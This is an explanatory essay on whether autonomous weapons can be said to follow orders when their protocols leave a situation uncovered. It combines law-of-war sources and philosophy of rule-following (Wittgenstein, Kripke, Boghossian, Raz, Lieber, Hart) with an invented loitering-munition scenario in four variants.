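# Can an autonomous weapon follow orders in a situation its protocols do not cover?

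## What an autonomous weapon is told before it is launched

An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. People decide to launch it and set the terms on which it works, and the weapon then searches for objects that fit those terms and strikes them. Armed forces have had simple weapons of this sort for decades. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that entered service in 1980 and searches, tracks, fires and assesses damage without operator input. Sari writes that armed forces have so far used such weapons mainly against missiles and aircraft, in places where civilians are mostly absent. He expects artificial intelligence and better sensors to widen the range of both targets and places.

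If nobody can direct the weapon after launch, the commander's wishes reach it only through instructions that people wrote beforehand. No set of instructions covers everything that can happen on a battlefield, so such a weapon will eventually encounter a situation that its instructions leave out. It is then unclear whether anything it does can count as following an order, what it ought to do, and who should answer for the result.

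### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition above slightly modifies the one in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, last revised in January 2023. It classifies a weapon by what it can do, whether or not an operator is supervising it. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the part of the directive's definition that covers supervised weapons.

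The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses nearly the same definition. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that, after activation, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a stored description of a type of target. The user therefore does not choose the specific object the weapon will hit, and probably will not know which object that will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. None of this requires artificial intelligence, and the ICRC counts landmines as crude autonomous weapons.

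A remotely piloted drone can look identical to an autonomous weapon from the ground, but a pilot watches its video over a radio link, picks the target and fires. The drone may fly itself home if the link fails, but the ICRC does not consider a weapon autonomous just because it can navigate on its own.

Guided missiles are a closer case, because many of them also work without any human action after launch. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, classes "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because they steer themselves towards a target that a person has already identified. For example, a crew might fire one at a particular ship on its screen. An autonomous weapon selects the individual target itself, so a crew could launch it to find and sink any ship of a certain class without picking which one.

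Governments make roughly the same distinction. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records that a group of government experts, meeting under a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, adopted a working characterization of these weapons on 4 September 2026. In a United Nations transcript of the group's closing days, the chair distinguishes a category of targets, within which the system determines what to attack, from a specific group that the attackers have chosen themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. Only a weapon that is given a category clearly falls within the characterization. The characterization does not bind anyone yet, and the Turkish outlet A News reports that the treaty's review conference in November 2026 gave the experts two more years and left open whether the eventual instrument will be legally binding.

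### Order, protocol, target profile, rules of engagement

An order is a commander's direction to a subordinate to bring about a result. "Destroy the air-defence radars in the northern sector by 14:00" specifies a result and a deadline, and leaves the recipient to decide the rest (the route, the means, which radar to hit first). The recipient is normally a person, such as the officer in charge of a launch crew. When the crew launches an autonomous weapon, it hands part of the task to a machine. People then easily speak as if the machine had received the order, though it isn't clear that a machine can receive one at all. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022), a philosopher's survey of the ethical arguments, refers to weapons "translating the orders given via their programming into action".

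The weapon carries a protocol, the full set of instructions and limits loaded into it at launch (unrelated to the treaties that diplomats call protocols). A protocol would typically contain a description of the target, the boundaries of the search area, a time window, conditions under which the weapon must hold fire, and instructions for ending the mission, such as self-destruction. An officer can ask what an order is for, but the weapon has only its protocol, which consists of quantities that sensors can measure and software can test. Somebody has to turn the order into those quantities before launch, and the weapon will lack anything that person leaves out.

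The most important part of the protocol here is the target profile, the set of sensor features that the weapon treats as marking a target. The ICRC's examples are the shape of a type of military vehicle, its infrared or radar signature, and its speed and direction. A profile describes a kind of object, not a particular one. Leveringhaus notes that programming a weapon to destroy enemy tanks confines it to tanks, but it would be hard to predict where and when it would attack, and which tank. People have usually done much of the selecting before the weapon attacks. Sari describes how NATO staffs narrow a large pool of candidate targets in stages, with legal and operational checks along the way, and he expects autonomous weapons to take over only late steps, such as comparing an object with a profile. On this account, the weapon does not choose its own enemies, but no person is present when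 it compares the profile with the actual object on the ground.

Rules of engagement are directions from a government or military headquarters on when and how its forces may use force. They apply in addition to the law of war, which US policy lists separately. They may be stricter than the law, for political or tactical reasons, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. A headquarters might bar all strikes within five kilometres of a border, and a programmer can write that rule into a protocol as a line on a map. A rule that soldiers may fire only on someone who shows hostile intent is much harder to program, because it depends on interpreting that person's behaviour.

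### What it means for the operator to be absent

"The operator is absent" can describe at least three situations, and a weapon may be in more than one of them at once.

An autonomous weapon may have no radio link because the enemy is jamming it, hills are blocking the signal, or the weapon is not transmitting so that it can avoid detection. The Congressional Research Service says a main reason for wanting such weapons is that they can operate where communications are poor or impossible. Without a link, the weapon cannot report what it has found, and nobody can call it off.

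An operator may have a link to the weapon but no time to use it. For example, an operator who supervises a naval gun against incoming missiles has a switch that stops the gun and perhaps a few seconds to decide. The operator is formally in control, but how useful that control is depends on whether anyone could notice an error and act on it in that time.

The operator may activate the weapon hours before it strikes, so even sound instructions rest on what people knew at activation. Vehicles move, troops retreat and civilians flee along roads that were empty in the morning. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to purely civilian use by the time of the strike. The bus was a lawful target only while it carried soldiers, but its shape stayed the same throughout.

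### Three rules of the law of war

Three of the rules on attacks in the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, are relevant to nearly everything that follows. All three appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also regards them as customary law.

- *Distinction*: attackers must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives.
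- *Proportionality*: nobody may launch an attack that can be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- *Precautions*: those who plan or decide on an attack must take feasible steps to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.

The ICRC's rule of distinction also bans attacks on people who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or surrendering. This matters for autonomous weapons because a combatant can become protected within seconds. The status of objects can change too. A tank, a warship or a military radar is a military objective by its nature, while a hotel is one only while troops are using it or in similar circumstances. The ICRC wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, because these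 keep their status for longer and are easier to tell apart from civilian objects.

These duties fall on people, but it is hard to say when a person should carry them out if the operator is absent. The ICRC holds that the attack begins when the weapon is activated, so the user must assess every possible strike in advance, across the whole area and period, including changes the user could reasonably foresee. Sari partly disagrees, arguing that the duty to verify applies to the actual object the weapon selects, and that nobody can fully carry it out before that object is known.

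### The radar hunt

We can test the different answers against one invented case. It involves a loitering weapon, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, circles over an area until its sensors find a target, and then dives into the target.

A commander wants to send aircraft across a stretch of enemy territory and orders the destruction of the air-defence radar vehicles in an area of 10 by 10 kilometres within two hours. A launch crew loads the protocol and activates the weapon. The enemy is jamming all radio traffic over the area, so the weapon will have no radio link there. The protocol contains the boundaries of the area, the two-hour window, a limit on the civilian harm expected from a strike, and a target profile, which describes the outline and heat pattern of a heavy truck with a tall mast. The profile does not require the radar to be transmitting, because crews switch their radars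 off to hide.

This case is easier than it could be in one respect, because a military radar is a military objective by nature, but in other respects it goes beyond ordinary practice. The ICRC reports that a human operator supervises almost all autonomous weapons in real time, that many are fixed in place, and that forces use most of them only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. The weapon in this case roams unsupervised over ground where people live. The case is still plausible, since Sari lists two Israeli loitering munitions, the Harpy and the Harop, among existing systems comparable to the Phalanx.

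The weapon finds an object that matches its profile. What the object is, and what is going on around it, differs between four variants.

In Variant A, the vehicle is an enemy radar, and before the weapon dives, the crew climbs out and stands beside the truck with raised hands. The truck is still a radar, but the crew has surrendered and nobody may attack them. The protocol does not cover surrender, and adding a rule for it would be difficult because no single gesture has an agreed meaning. The ICRC notes that some states read a white flag as surrender and others as a wish to talk. It also warns that a soldier putting down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor data.

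In Variant B, the vehicle is an enemy radar, and a group of civilians has taken shelter beside it. Twenty minutes of the two hours remain. A strike now would exceed the protocol's limit on civilian harm. If the weapon waits, the civilians may move on, or time may run out with the radar intact and the aircraft on their way. The protocol sets both the deadline and the limit, but does not specify what the weapon should do if it cannot satisfy both.

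**Variant C: capture.** The vehicle was an enemy radar at launch, but the commander's own troops have since captured it and are driving it back to their lines. It matches the profile perfectly because it is the truck the profile was meant to catch, and neither its outline nor its heat pattern shows that it has been captured.

In **Variant D (the crane)**, the object is a civilian crane truck with its boom raised. To the weapon's sensor, it has the same outline and warmth as a radar vehicle. The ICRC describes a similar danger, in which civilians fleeing in utility trucks could easily trigger a weapon meant to hit trucks of the same shape that enemy soldiers have taken over. This is the only variant in which the weapon misidentifies the type of vehicle, and no sensor reading marks the case as unusual.

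### Three questions about one strike

Suppose the weapon strikes in variant C. It was ordered to destroy radar vehicles in the area, and it destroyed one, but no commander would accept the death of friendly soldiers as what they had ordered. Whether the weapon followed its order depends on how much of an order's content is in its wording, and on whether a machine that matches shapes can follow orders at all.

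Judging whether the weapon did what it should have done requires standards other than the order, above all the law of war and ordinary morality. If the weapon in variant B circles until its time runs out, it has not delivered the result the commander wanted, but it may well have been right to hold fire. An order can also be unlawful, in which case a weapon that carries it out exactly does something it should not.

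In variant D the strike is plainly a mistake, but that alone does not show that the commander, the launch crew, the programmers, the manufacturer or the state is to blame. If there was no reason to expect cranes in the area, everyone involved may have taken proper care. If the commander knew that a building site lay inside the boundary and launched anyway, the weapon would behave the same way, but the attack would be indiscriminate on the ICRC's account, because the user could reasonably have expected civilian vehicles to trigger a strike.

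## Conforming to an order and following it

Suppose a commander orders the destruction of an enemy radar vehicle, and ten minutes later a landslide buries it. The commander gets the result the order specified, but nobody would claim that the landslide followed the order. A soldier who blew up the vehicle because of the order would have followed it, whereas the landslide would have happened anyway.

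*Conforming* to an order means doing what the commander ordered, whatever the cause. *Following* it means doing so because the commander ordered it. An autonomous weapon falls somewhere between a landslide that happens to produce the ordered result and a soldier who obeys the order. A crew set the weapon up to carry out the order, so its strike is no coincidence, but the weapon is not aware that the order exists.

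### The pupil who adds two

Much of the modern discussion starts from Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which compares following a rule with obeying an order. In one example, a teacher trains a pupil to write out series of numbers on command. At the order "+2" the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, and he passes every test up to 1000. When the teacher tells him to continue past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil is baffled because he thinks he went on in the same way. It is as if he had always understood the order to mean adding 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000, and so on.

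The teacher will want to reply that the right step is the one he meant. Wittgenstein accepts that the teacher meant 1002 to come after 1000, but the teacher need not have thought of that step when he gave the order, let alone of the infinitely many others. Saying he meant it is more like saying that he would have answered "1002" if somebody had asked him at the time. Similarly, the commander in the radar hunt never thought about captured trucks, but would have ruled them out at once if a staff officer had asked. A recipient who has only the wording of the order has no access to the answer the commander would have given.

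More explanation does not remove the difficulty, because someone can misunderstand the explanation too. With enough ingenuity, we can interpret any action as fitting any rule. Wittgenstein concludes that people usually act on a rule without interpreting it first. They have learned to respond to it, as walkers learn to turn the way a signpost points. But this training explains only what causes the walker to turn. The walker is going by the signpost only if there is also a regular use of signposts, a custom that makes one response right and another wrong. For the same reason, he denies that giving or understanding an order could have happened only once in history.

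Engineers can make a weapon react to a certain shape, but the custom of following orders exists among people. Soldiers share an understanding of what counts as destroying an enemy's air defences, and it excludes blowing up a truck that their own side has captured.

Machines do not escape the pupil's problem just because their design seems to fix what they will do. Wittgenstein argues that a design fixes every movement only for a machine as we picture it in a drawing. The parts of a real machine can bend, break or melt. Similarly, a protocol on paper may fix the weapon's response to every possible sensor reading, but the actual weapon may have a cracked lens. Even a weapon that works perfectly does only what its design determines, which may not be what the commander ordered.

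### What a test record leaves open

The philosopher Saul Kripke turned the pupil's case into a more general puzzle in 1982. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out his argument. In it, someone who has never worked with numbers as large as 57 adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different operation, "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done fits both operations, so their past use of "plus" does not settle whether the right answer is 125 or 5.

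If the person appeals to a general instruction, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, the sceptic can raise the same doubt about what "count" meant. The person's disposition to give the ordinary sum doesn't answer the sceptic either. Some numbers are too large for anyone to have a disposition to add them, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. A disposition is also a fact about what someone will do, whereas the meaning of "plus" is supposed to settle which answer is correct. Kripke also rejects the idea that the person embodies a machine for addition.

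Weapons testers face this puzzle in practice. Suppose they test the radar-hunting weapon on a thousand vehicles standing in for enemy radars, and it strikes every one. That record fits the rule "strike enemy radar vehicles", but it also fits "strike radar vehicles, whoever holds them" and "strike anything warm with the outline of a heavy truck and a tall mast". Testing the weapon on the captured radar in variant C would show whether its strikes depend on who holds the vehicle, and testing it on the crane in variant D would show whether it reacts only to outline and warmth. If engineers wrote the target profile by hand, they can read it and see that the weapon reacts to outline and warmth. They then know what the weapon will do, but they still have to ask the commander which vehicles the order covered.

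Philosophers disagree about how much the pupil's case proves, and Ginsborg (2020) compares the main readings in *Wittgenstein on Going On*. Kripke and Crispin Wright think the example threatens the ordinary idea that a rule we have already grasped settles new cases. John McDowell thinks the threat arises only for someone who looks at a practice from outside, and that people who share the practice of adding can simply know what "add two" requires. Ginsborg objects that McDowell credits the pupil with a rule he is still learning. She thinks the pupil's mistake is more basic, because 1004 does not fit what he wrote before, and people need this sense of fit before they can grasp rules at all.

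None of these readings makes it easier to say that the weapon follows orders. If McDowell is right, understanding an order requires taking part in a practice with other people. Ginsborg describes continuing a series as consciously conforming to what one did before. A program that compares outlines doesn't take part in such a practice or consciously conform to what it did before.

### Acting because of the order

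Boghossian (2008), in *Epistemic Rules*, offers a more exact account of following. He imagines someone with a rule of answering any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. A person who answers one email at once may just have felt like it. The person is following the rule only if their acceptance of the rule is their reason for replying. Boghossian sets out four conditions:

- *Acceptance*: the person has in some way accepted the rule.
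- *Correctness*: given that acceptance, the person acts correctly by doing what the rule requires when its condition holds, and incorrectly otherwise.
- *Explanation*: the person's acceptance of the rule explains the action.
- *Rationalisation*: the acceptance also makes sense of the action as something the person does for a reason.

Following an order does not require succeeding at it. Boghossian points out that people can follow a rule and still fail to conform to it, because they do not notice that its condition holds or because they make a mistake while trying. A soldier who searches all afternoon for the radar and misses it was still following the order.

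Rationalisation does not require a good rule either. A gambler who bets on black because he believes it is due after a long run of reds acts for a reason, though a bad one. Similarly, a soldier can follow an unlawful order, and following it does not make the act right. We can also judge people by rules they are not following. In Boghossian's example, a woman who bets all her money on a roulette hunch is irrational even if she has no rule in mind. We can therefore judge whether a strike conformed to an order before deciding whether a weapon can follow orders.

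The closest parallel to the weapon is a variation on the email case, in which a malicious scientist accepts the email rule and programs someone else's brain to reply to every message at once. Boghossian denies that the programmed person is following the rule, though he allows that the person's brain might be. Like the scientist, but without the malice, the launch crew accepts the commander's order and sets up a device that will act on it. The crew follows the order by launching the weapon, which is in the position of the programmed brain.

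Boghossian's account covers rules of every kind, but the recipient of an order is also not supposed to reconsider whether to do what it requires. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz built his theory of authority on this feature. Moore (2023) explains in *Requiem for a Concept* that Raz thought an order gives its recipient an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act for certain other reasons. If a friend asks to borrow a truck from a captain, the captain has a new reason to lend it and may weigh that reason against the inconvenience. A threat works in the same way. An order from someone with legitimate authority also gives the captain a reason to act, but it bars the captain from weighing the pros and cons again. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, quotes Raz as writing that people under an authority "ought to do as he says because he says so".

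On this account, a weapon is not the ideal subordinate, even though it never second-guesses anyone. A soldier who thinks a mission is pointless and carries it out anyway sets aside their own judgment. The order did not displace any judgment of the weapon's own, because the weapon had no view on whether the radar was worth destroying.

Raz adds that an authority's decision replaces the reasons on which it depends. A commander who has compared the value of a safe flight path with the cost of a loitering weapon has settled that comparison for subordinates. But the commander may never have considered the lives of a radar crew that surrenders. On a natural reading of Raz, a soldier who sees the raised hands in variant A can reconsider without overriding the commander, who made no decision on that point.

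Some philosophers reply that an order is a very weighty reason but does not exclude other reasons. Darwall, in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, agrees with Raz that orders exclude some reasons, but disagrees about why. Raz normally justifies authority by arguing that people comply better with the reasons they already have if they treat the authority's directives as binding. Darwall holds that real authority makes people accountable for complying. The radar-hunting weapon fits neither view, because it has no reasons of its own to comply with and nobody can hold it accountable.

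### Schieman's three difficulties

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman 2022) applies Boghossian's ideas to lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Kevin Schieman, of the US Military Academy at West Point, is responding to the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in 2009 that armies should build such weapons if they would keep to the law of war more reliably than soldiers do. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops returning from Iraq that found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture, and noted that robots would feel no anger or fear. Without challenging Arkin's goal, Schieman argues that following the law is much harder than it looks, and that people miss the difficulty because they follow it so easily.

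One difficulty is that the law contains many kinds of rule. Some are commands, while others resemble the rules of chess, which require White to move first and permit a player to castle in certain positions. Rules also range from those that apply to one exact situation to principles such as "treat people with respect", which cover countless situations without naming any. Schieman puts computer instructions at the exact end of this range. Each one is simple, but an operating system may need around 100 million lines of them. As a child he could tell his parents' orders from the rules of a game he had chosen to play, but a programmer would have to spell out that difference for a computer.

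Vague words are another obstacle. Additional Protocol I requires forces to take "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. What this requires depends almost entirely on the meaning of "reasonable", which may vary between communities. Schieman compares the problem with telling his son not to hit people. He probably means that the boy should never hit anyone who is not physically harming him, but even this leaves out some cases, and adding "unless it is strictly necessary" would make the rule vague again.

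The last difficulty, which Schieman calls the global reasoning problem, is that rules rarely apply one at a time. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". This is interpreted in a US Army manual of 1956 as a ban on assassination, a meaning a newcomer could hardly work out from the sentence alone. Rules can also conflict. The First Geneva Convention of 1949 protects medical vehicles that carry a red cross or red crescent, to spare the wounded. In counter-insurgency campaigns, rules of engagement have often allowed soldiers to attack unmarked vehicles that appeared to be giving medical care, because fighters also used such vehicles to recover weapons and intelligence. Soldiers have to balance the purpose of the Convention against their local rules.

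The difficulties Schieman describes with laws also affect orders, because a soldier has to reconcile every order with the law of war and the rules of engagement. In variant B, the deadline and the limit on civilian harm are clear, and the protocol lacks only a rule for choosing between them.

MacIntosh (2014), in *Firing, Forgetting and How Rule-of-Law-Values Require Automation of the Rule of Law*, is more optimistic. He defends automating both war and law by appealing to similarities between the structure of law and morality and the structure of automata. The resemblance is real for exact commands, but much weaker for a rule that depends on the word "reasonable". Schieman treats whether machines can overcome these difficulties as an open research question.

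### Is compliance enough?

If a weapon strikes what it should and spares what it should, a commander may not care whether it followed a rule or merely behaved as if it had. Schieman admits some sympathy for this objection. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, supports it by challenging critics who argue that these weapons can never comply with the law because machines lack human understanding. Civilians are just as safe with a weapon that complies without understanding the law as with one that understands it, as long as both really do comply.

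Schieman first replies that accidental compliance is too weak a standard. As he types, he complies with a hypothetical rule requiring shoes at the computer and with the rule against unjustified killing, but neither rule is guiding him. He adds that criminal guilt usually depends on what people intended as well as what they did. This is a fair account of the difference between complying with a rule and following it, but it gives a commander who wants only results no reason to care about the difference.

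His second reply, about prediction, is harder to dismiss. Schieman expects that a system trained on many examples of lawful attacks, but not given the law itself, would at best learn something close to the law. It might learn "do not target civilians, other things being equal" instead of "never target civilians", and nobody could be confident which it had learned. He also describes such systems as good at cases that resemble their training data and poor at unfamiliar ones. That was a judgment about the technology of the early 2020s, and he allows that larger models may develop new abilities. The problem of telling which rule a system has learned is more lasting, because it is a practical form of Kripke's puzzle.

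Compliance may therefore be all a commander needs, but past compliance is only limited evidence of how a soldier or weapon will handle a new kind of case. A commander who knows that a soldier has understood and accepted an order has more reason to expect the soldier to handle such a case well, although Arkin's survey gives reason not to rely on this too heavily. Giving the weapon explicit rules, as Schieman's argument suggests, would make it easier to inspect but would not cover the missing cases. The protocol in variant A would still contain nothing about surrender even if engineers had written every line of it by hand.

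### Obeying without the power to disobey

Schieman contrasts two if-then instructions. The first is a household command: if the dishwasher is empty, rinse your dish and put it in. The second is from the program of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape: if the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right. A child who ignores the household command may get into trouble, but Schieman writes that for the machine, disobedience "is not even a possibility".

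Being unable to disobey may not prevent the machine from obeying. Obedience seems to involve choosing to comply, but some people who cannot disobey still seem to obey. Wittgenstein remarks that when someone he fears orders him to continue a series, he acts quickly and with complete certainty. Someone might be so frightened, or so loyal, that they could not seriously consider refusing, and we would still say that they obeyed.

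Suppose we change Boghossian's example so that the scientist's device stays idle unless the person is about to ignore an email. The person accepts the rule, answers every email because of it, and never triggers the device. This person follows the rule even though they could not have broken it. (The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made cases of this kind famous in the debate about free will.) The Turing machine does not count as following its instruction, because it does not act on the instruction as a reason. Adding a random element that sometimes made it do something else would not change this.

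The claim that a weapon cannot disobey also needs qualification, because the protocol is not the order. A weapon with hand-written software cannot refuse its protocol, but it can act against the order, though not out of defiance. In variant C, it executes every line correctly and kills the commander's own troops. Schieman's contrast is also less clear for a system that has learned its behaviour from data. Like the Turing machine, its processor cannot refuse an instruction, but the system as a whole may depart from what its makers told it to do.

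### A weaker sense of following

In everyday speech, people use "follow" more broadly than these arguments allow. They say that a calculator follows the rules of addition, and Boghossian agrees that there is something right in this. The rule is built into the calculator and explains its answers. The calculator meets his first three conditions in a weakened form and fails only rationalisation, because it does not act for reasons. He calls this the sub-personal sense of following a rule, and also applies it to how a person's brain works.

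For orders, we can call the weaker sense *causal guidance*. An order guides a weapon if its content reliably shapes what the weapon does, through the crew and the protocol, so that a different order would have led to different behaviour. If the commander had ordered the destruction of fuel trucks, the crew would have loaded another target profile, and the weapon would have searched for fuel trucks. An order can also cause the right result without guiding the weapon, as it would if the radio signal carrying it happened to set off a mine under the radar vehicle.

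Wittgenstein's signpost example suggests an objection, which is that a causal link between the sign and someone's turning left explains the turn but does not make it correct. A defender of causal guidance can accept this. The standard of correctness comes from the commander, the crew and the other soldiers who treat some strikes as successes and others as errors. The weapon follows orders in the weaker sense only because these people use it as part of their own practice of giving and carrying out orders.

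### Three standards applied to the radar hunt

We can judge a strike by three standards: whether it conforms to the order, whether the order causally guided it, and whether the weapon acted for the reason that the commander had ordered the strike.

Suppose first that the weapon finds an ordinary enemy radar vehicle with its crew at work inside and no civilians nearby. The strike conforms to the order, and the order guided the weapon to its target. The launch crew fired the weapon for the reason that the commander had ordered it, but the weapon itself did not act for that reason. In practice, this difference would not matter to the commander or the launch crew, because the strike achieved the result they wanted.

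Variants A and C both involve a *gap*, a situation that the protocol does not cover, or covers only because of how it happens to be worded. In variant A, the radar's crew has surrendered beside the truck. The strike conforms to the order's wording, because the commander ordered the destruction of radar vehicles and this is one. But if the order carries an unspoken exception for people who surrender, the strike violates it. We cannot judge whether the strike conforms until someone has decided what the order covered.

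We can test whether the order causally guided the weapon by imagining that the commander had stated the exception. Because surrender is hard to program, the crew might have refused to launch or used a cruder rule, such as holding fire whenever anyone stands outside the truck. If the crew had loaded the original protocol anyway, the weapon would have struck just as before. In that case, the order guided the weapon towards radar vehicles but did not guide how it treated people who surrender.

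A soldier with a clear view of the truck would be in a better position. Someone who acts for the reason that the commander gave an order can see the raised hands, realise that the commander did not have this in mind, and hold fire. The weapon has no such option, since it was not acting for that reason in the first place. (Whether any machine could act for reasons, including moral ones, is a separate dispute.)

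In variant C the commander's own troops are driving the captured radar home. The strike again conforms to the order's wording, because the truck is a radar vehicle inside the area and within the two hours, but not to the order as the commander would have explained it. Causal guidance is limited in a similar way, since the order guided the weapon to radar vehicles but not specifically to enemy ones. If the commander had specified "enemy radar vehicles only", the crew would probably have loaded the same profile, because the weapon's sensors cannot tell who is driving.

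A human soldier who had only the same sensor image and had not heard about the capture would probably fire too. On Boghossian's account, this soldier would still be following an order to destroy enemy radars, but would have failed to notice that its condition no longer held. Following an order in the full sense therefore does not prevent this kind of mistake. It does make a difference if the soldier knows about the capture. Holding fire would then serve the order better than its wording required, and a soldier who fired anyway, citing the wording, would be using the order as an excuse.

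Of the three standards, causal guidance is the easiest to apply at a gap, because engineers can change the order and check whether the weapon's behaviour changes. This test shows where the guidance stops, but not what the weapon should do beyond that point. The weapon fails the standard of acting for the reason in every case, whether or not there is a gap. That standard is more useful when applied to a person, who can respond to a gap by asking what the commander was trying to achieve. We cannot say whether the strike in variant C conformed to the order until we know how much of the commander's intent, meaning the purpose and end state that the order serves, is part of the order itself.

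## How far an order reaches beyond its words

No commander puts everything they mean into the words of an order, and trying to would not help. The jurist Francis Lieber illustrated this in *Legal and Political Hermeneutics* (1839) by imagining a housekeeper who gives a servant some money and tells him to "fetch some soupmeat".

The servant has to work out at least eight things she left unsaid. He should go soon. The money is for the meat, not a present. He should buy the cuts that this household usually puts in soup, get good meat at a fair price, and use the family's butcher or a stall nearby. He should return the change, add nothing nasty to the meat, and bring it home for the family instead of keeping it.

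If the housekeeper had listed all eight points, each would have needed its own explanation, such as how near "nearby" is or what price is fair in a bad year. Lieber compares this with nursery tales about a pedant who starves because he is so anxious to be clear that he never manages to ask for food. William Hammond, who edited the 1880 edition, added the real case of a boiler explosion that killed a fireman on a Thames steamboat in 1838. The coroner's jury described the explosion in such detail that they estimated the scalding water at ten gallons and the burning cinders at half a bushel. A court still found their statement defective because they had not said when the explosion or the death happened. The jury had written that the man "instantly died", but the judges did not think this established the time of death.

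Lieber holds that common sense and good faith supply what an order's words leave out. A servant sent for soup meat uses common sense to pick a cut that suits soup. He also needs good faith, so that he doesn't exploit the wording. Some medieval bishops did exploit the wording of church law, which forbade them to shed blood, by riding into battle with smooth maces and clubbing people to death.

A weapon has no motive to twist an order's wording, but because it also lacks good faith, it can produce much the same result as someone who does. In variant C it destroys a captured radar with friendly soldiers aboard, as a saboteur might do while claiming to obey. Eskridge (1995), in *Fetch Some Soupmeat*, adds that the housekeeper's order seems simple only because she and the servant share assumptions that stay true while he carries it out. The launch crew may share all the commander's assumptions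 when they fire the weapon, but the weapon cannot notice if one of them later stops being true.

### Interpretation and construction

Lieber distinguishes *interpretation*, which is finding out what the author meant by the words, from *construction*, which is using what the words say to draw conclusions about something they do not cover. He describes such conclusions as within the spirit of a text but not its letter.

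Lieber illustrates the difference between interpretation and construction with a will. Thomas Cumming, who had made a fortune in the United States, left a large sum to his nephew in England, also called Thomas Cumming. The nephew had died before his uncle made the will, leaving a son, a third Thomas Cumming, whom the uncle had never heard of. The boy cannot get the money through interpretation, because his great-uncle could not have meant someone he did not know existed. Lieber thinks the boy can get it through construction, because the will shows that the old man wanted the money to go to the English branch of the family.

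Lieber's book describes three situations in which interpretation is not enough, as Klass, in *Interpretation and Construction 1*, explains. The text may contradict itself, a case may arise that its author did not foresee, or its plain meaning may clash with a higher rule, such as a constitution or a basic moral principle. The radar hunt contains something like each of these:

- In variant B, the deadline and the limit on civilian harm may come into conflict once civilians shelter beside the radar.
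- In variant C, the commander did not foresee that an enemy radar would change hands during the mission. Much of this case needs only interpretation, though, since a commander who orders an attack on air-defence radars obviously means the enemy's.
- In variant A, the wording covers the truck, but the law of war protects the crew who have surrendered beside it.

The weapon's only error in Variant D is mistaking a crane for a radar. A crane is not a radar on any reading of the order, so the case requires neither interpretation nor construction.

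Lieber also writes that officers leave whatever is well known out of their orders, because they are not writing a lasting rule for strangers. The recipient should therefore read an order in light of the issuer's known purpose. Lieber had heard that the Prussian general Scharnhorst's first order to arm the whole country in 1813 fitted on a small parchment tablet. It would have achieved nothing if its recipients had not read it very broadly. But Lieber calls construction dangerous as well as indispensable, and says that recipients interpret orders at their own "responsibility and peril". A weapon cannot take on that responsibility, so the people who launch it need to do the interpreting beforehand.

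### A clear core and a doubtful edge

Words also have unclear boundaries, a separate problem from what the speaker leaves out. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. In Hart's view, as Schauer (2008) describes it in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a "penumbra" of uncertain ones.

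Hart later called this feature open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart writes that law has to refer mainly to classes of people, acts and things, so it works only if people can generally recognise particular cases as belonging to those classes. He attributes the doubtful cases to lawmakers' inability to foresee every combination of facts, and to their aims being unsettled for cases they have never considered.

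The phrase "air-defence radar vehicle" has a core of clear cases and an edge of doubtful ones too. An enemy radar with its crew at work is in the core. A truck that only processes data from a radar elsewhere is at the edge, and so is a radar that has lost its antenna. The target profile has a different boundary. It includes the crane in variant D, which is well outside anything the commander's words could cover. The software also has to classify every object as a match or not, so it can return a plain match for an object that would make a soldier hesitate.

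In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Hart's critic Lon Fuller imagined citizens who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, in the park as a memorial. Anybody would call the truck a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule against vehicles in the park keeps it out. Fuller thought we could not tell without asking what the rule was for. Schauer points out that this example challenges the core of the rule's meaning and not just the edge, because if Fuller is right, language alone cannot settle even the clear cases.

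The captured radar in variant C is much like Fuller's truck. It fits the order's wording perfectly, but the commander would have no reason to want it destroyed. If Fuller is right, a case is easy when wording and purpose agree. It would then not be enough for a weapon to hold fire only when a target fits the wording poorly, because some of the worst errors involve targets that fit it perfectly.

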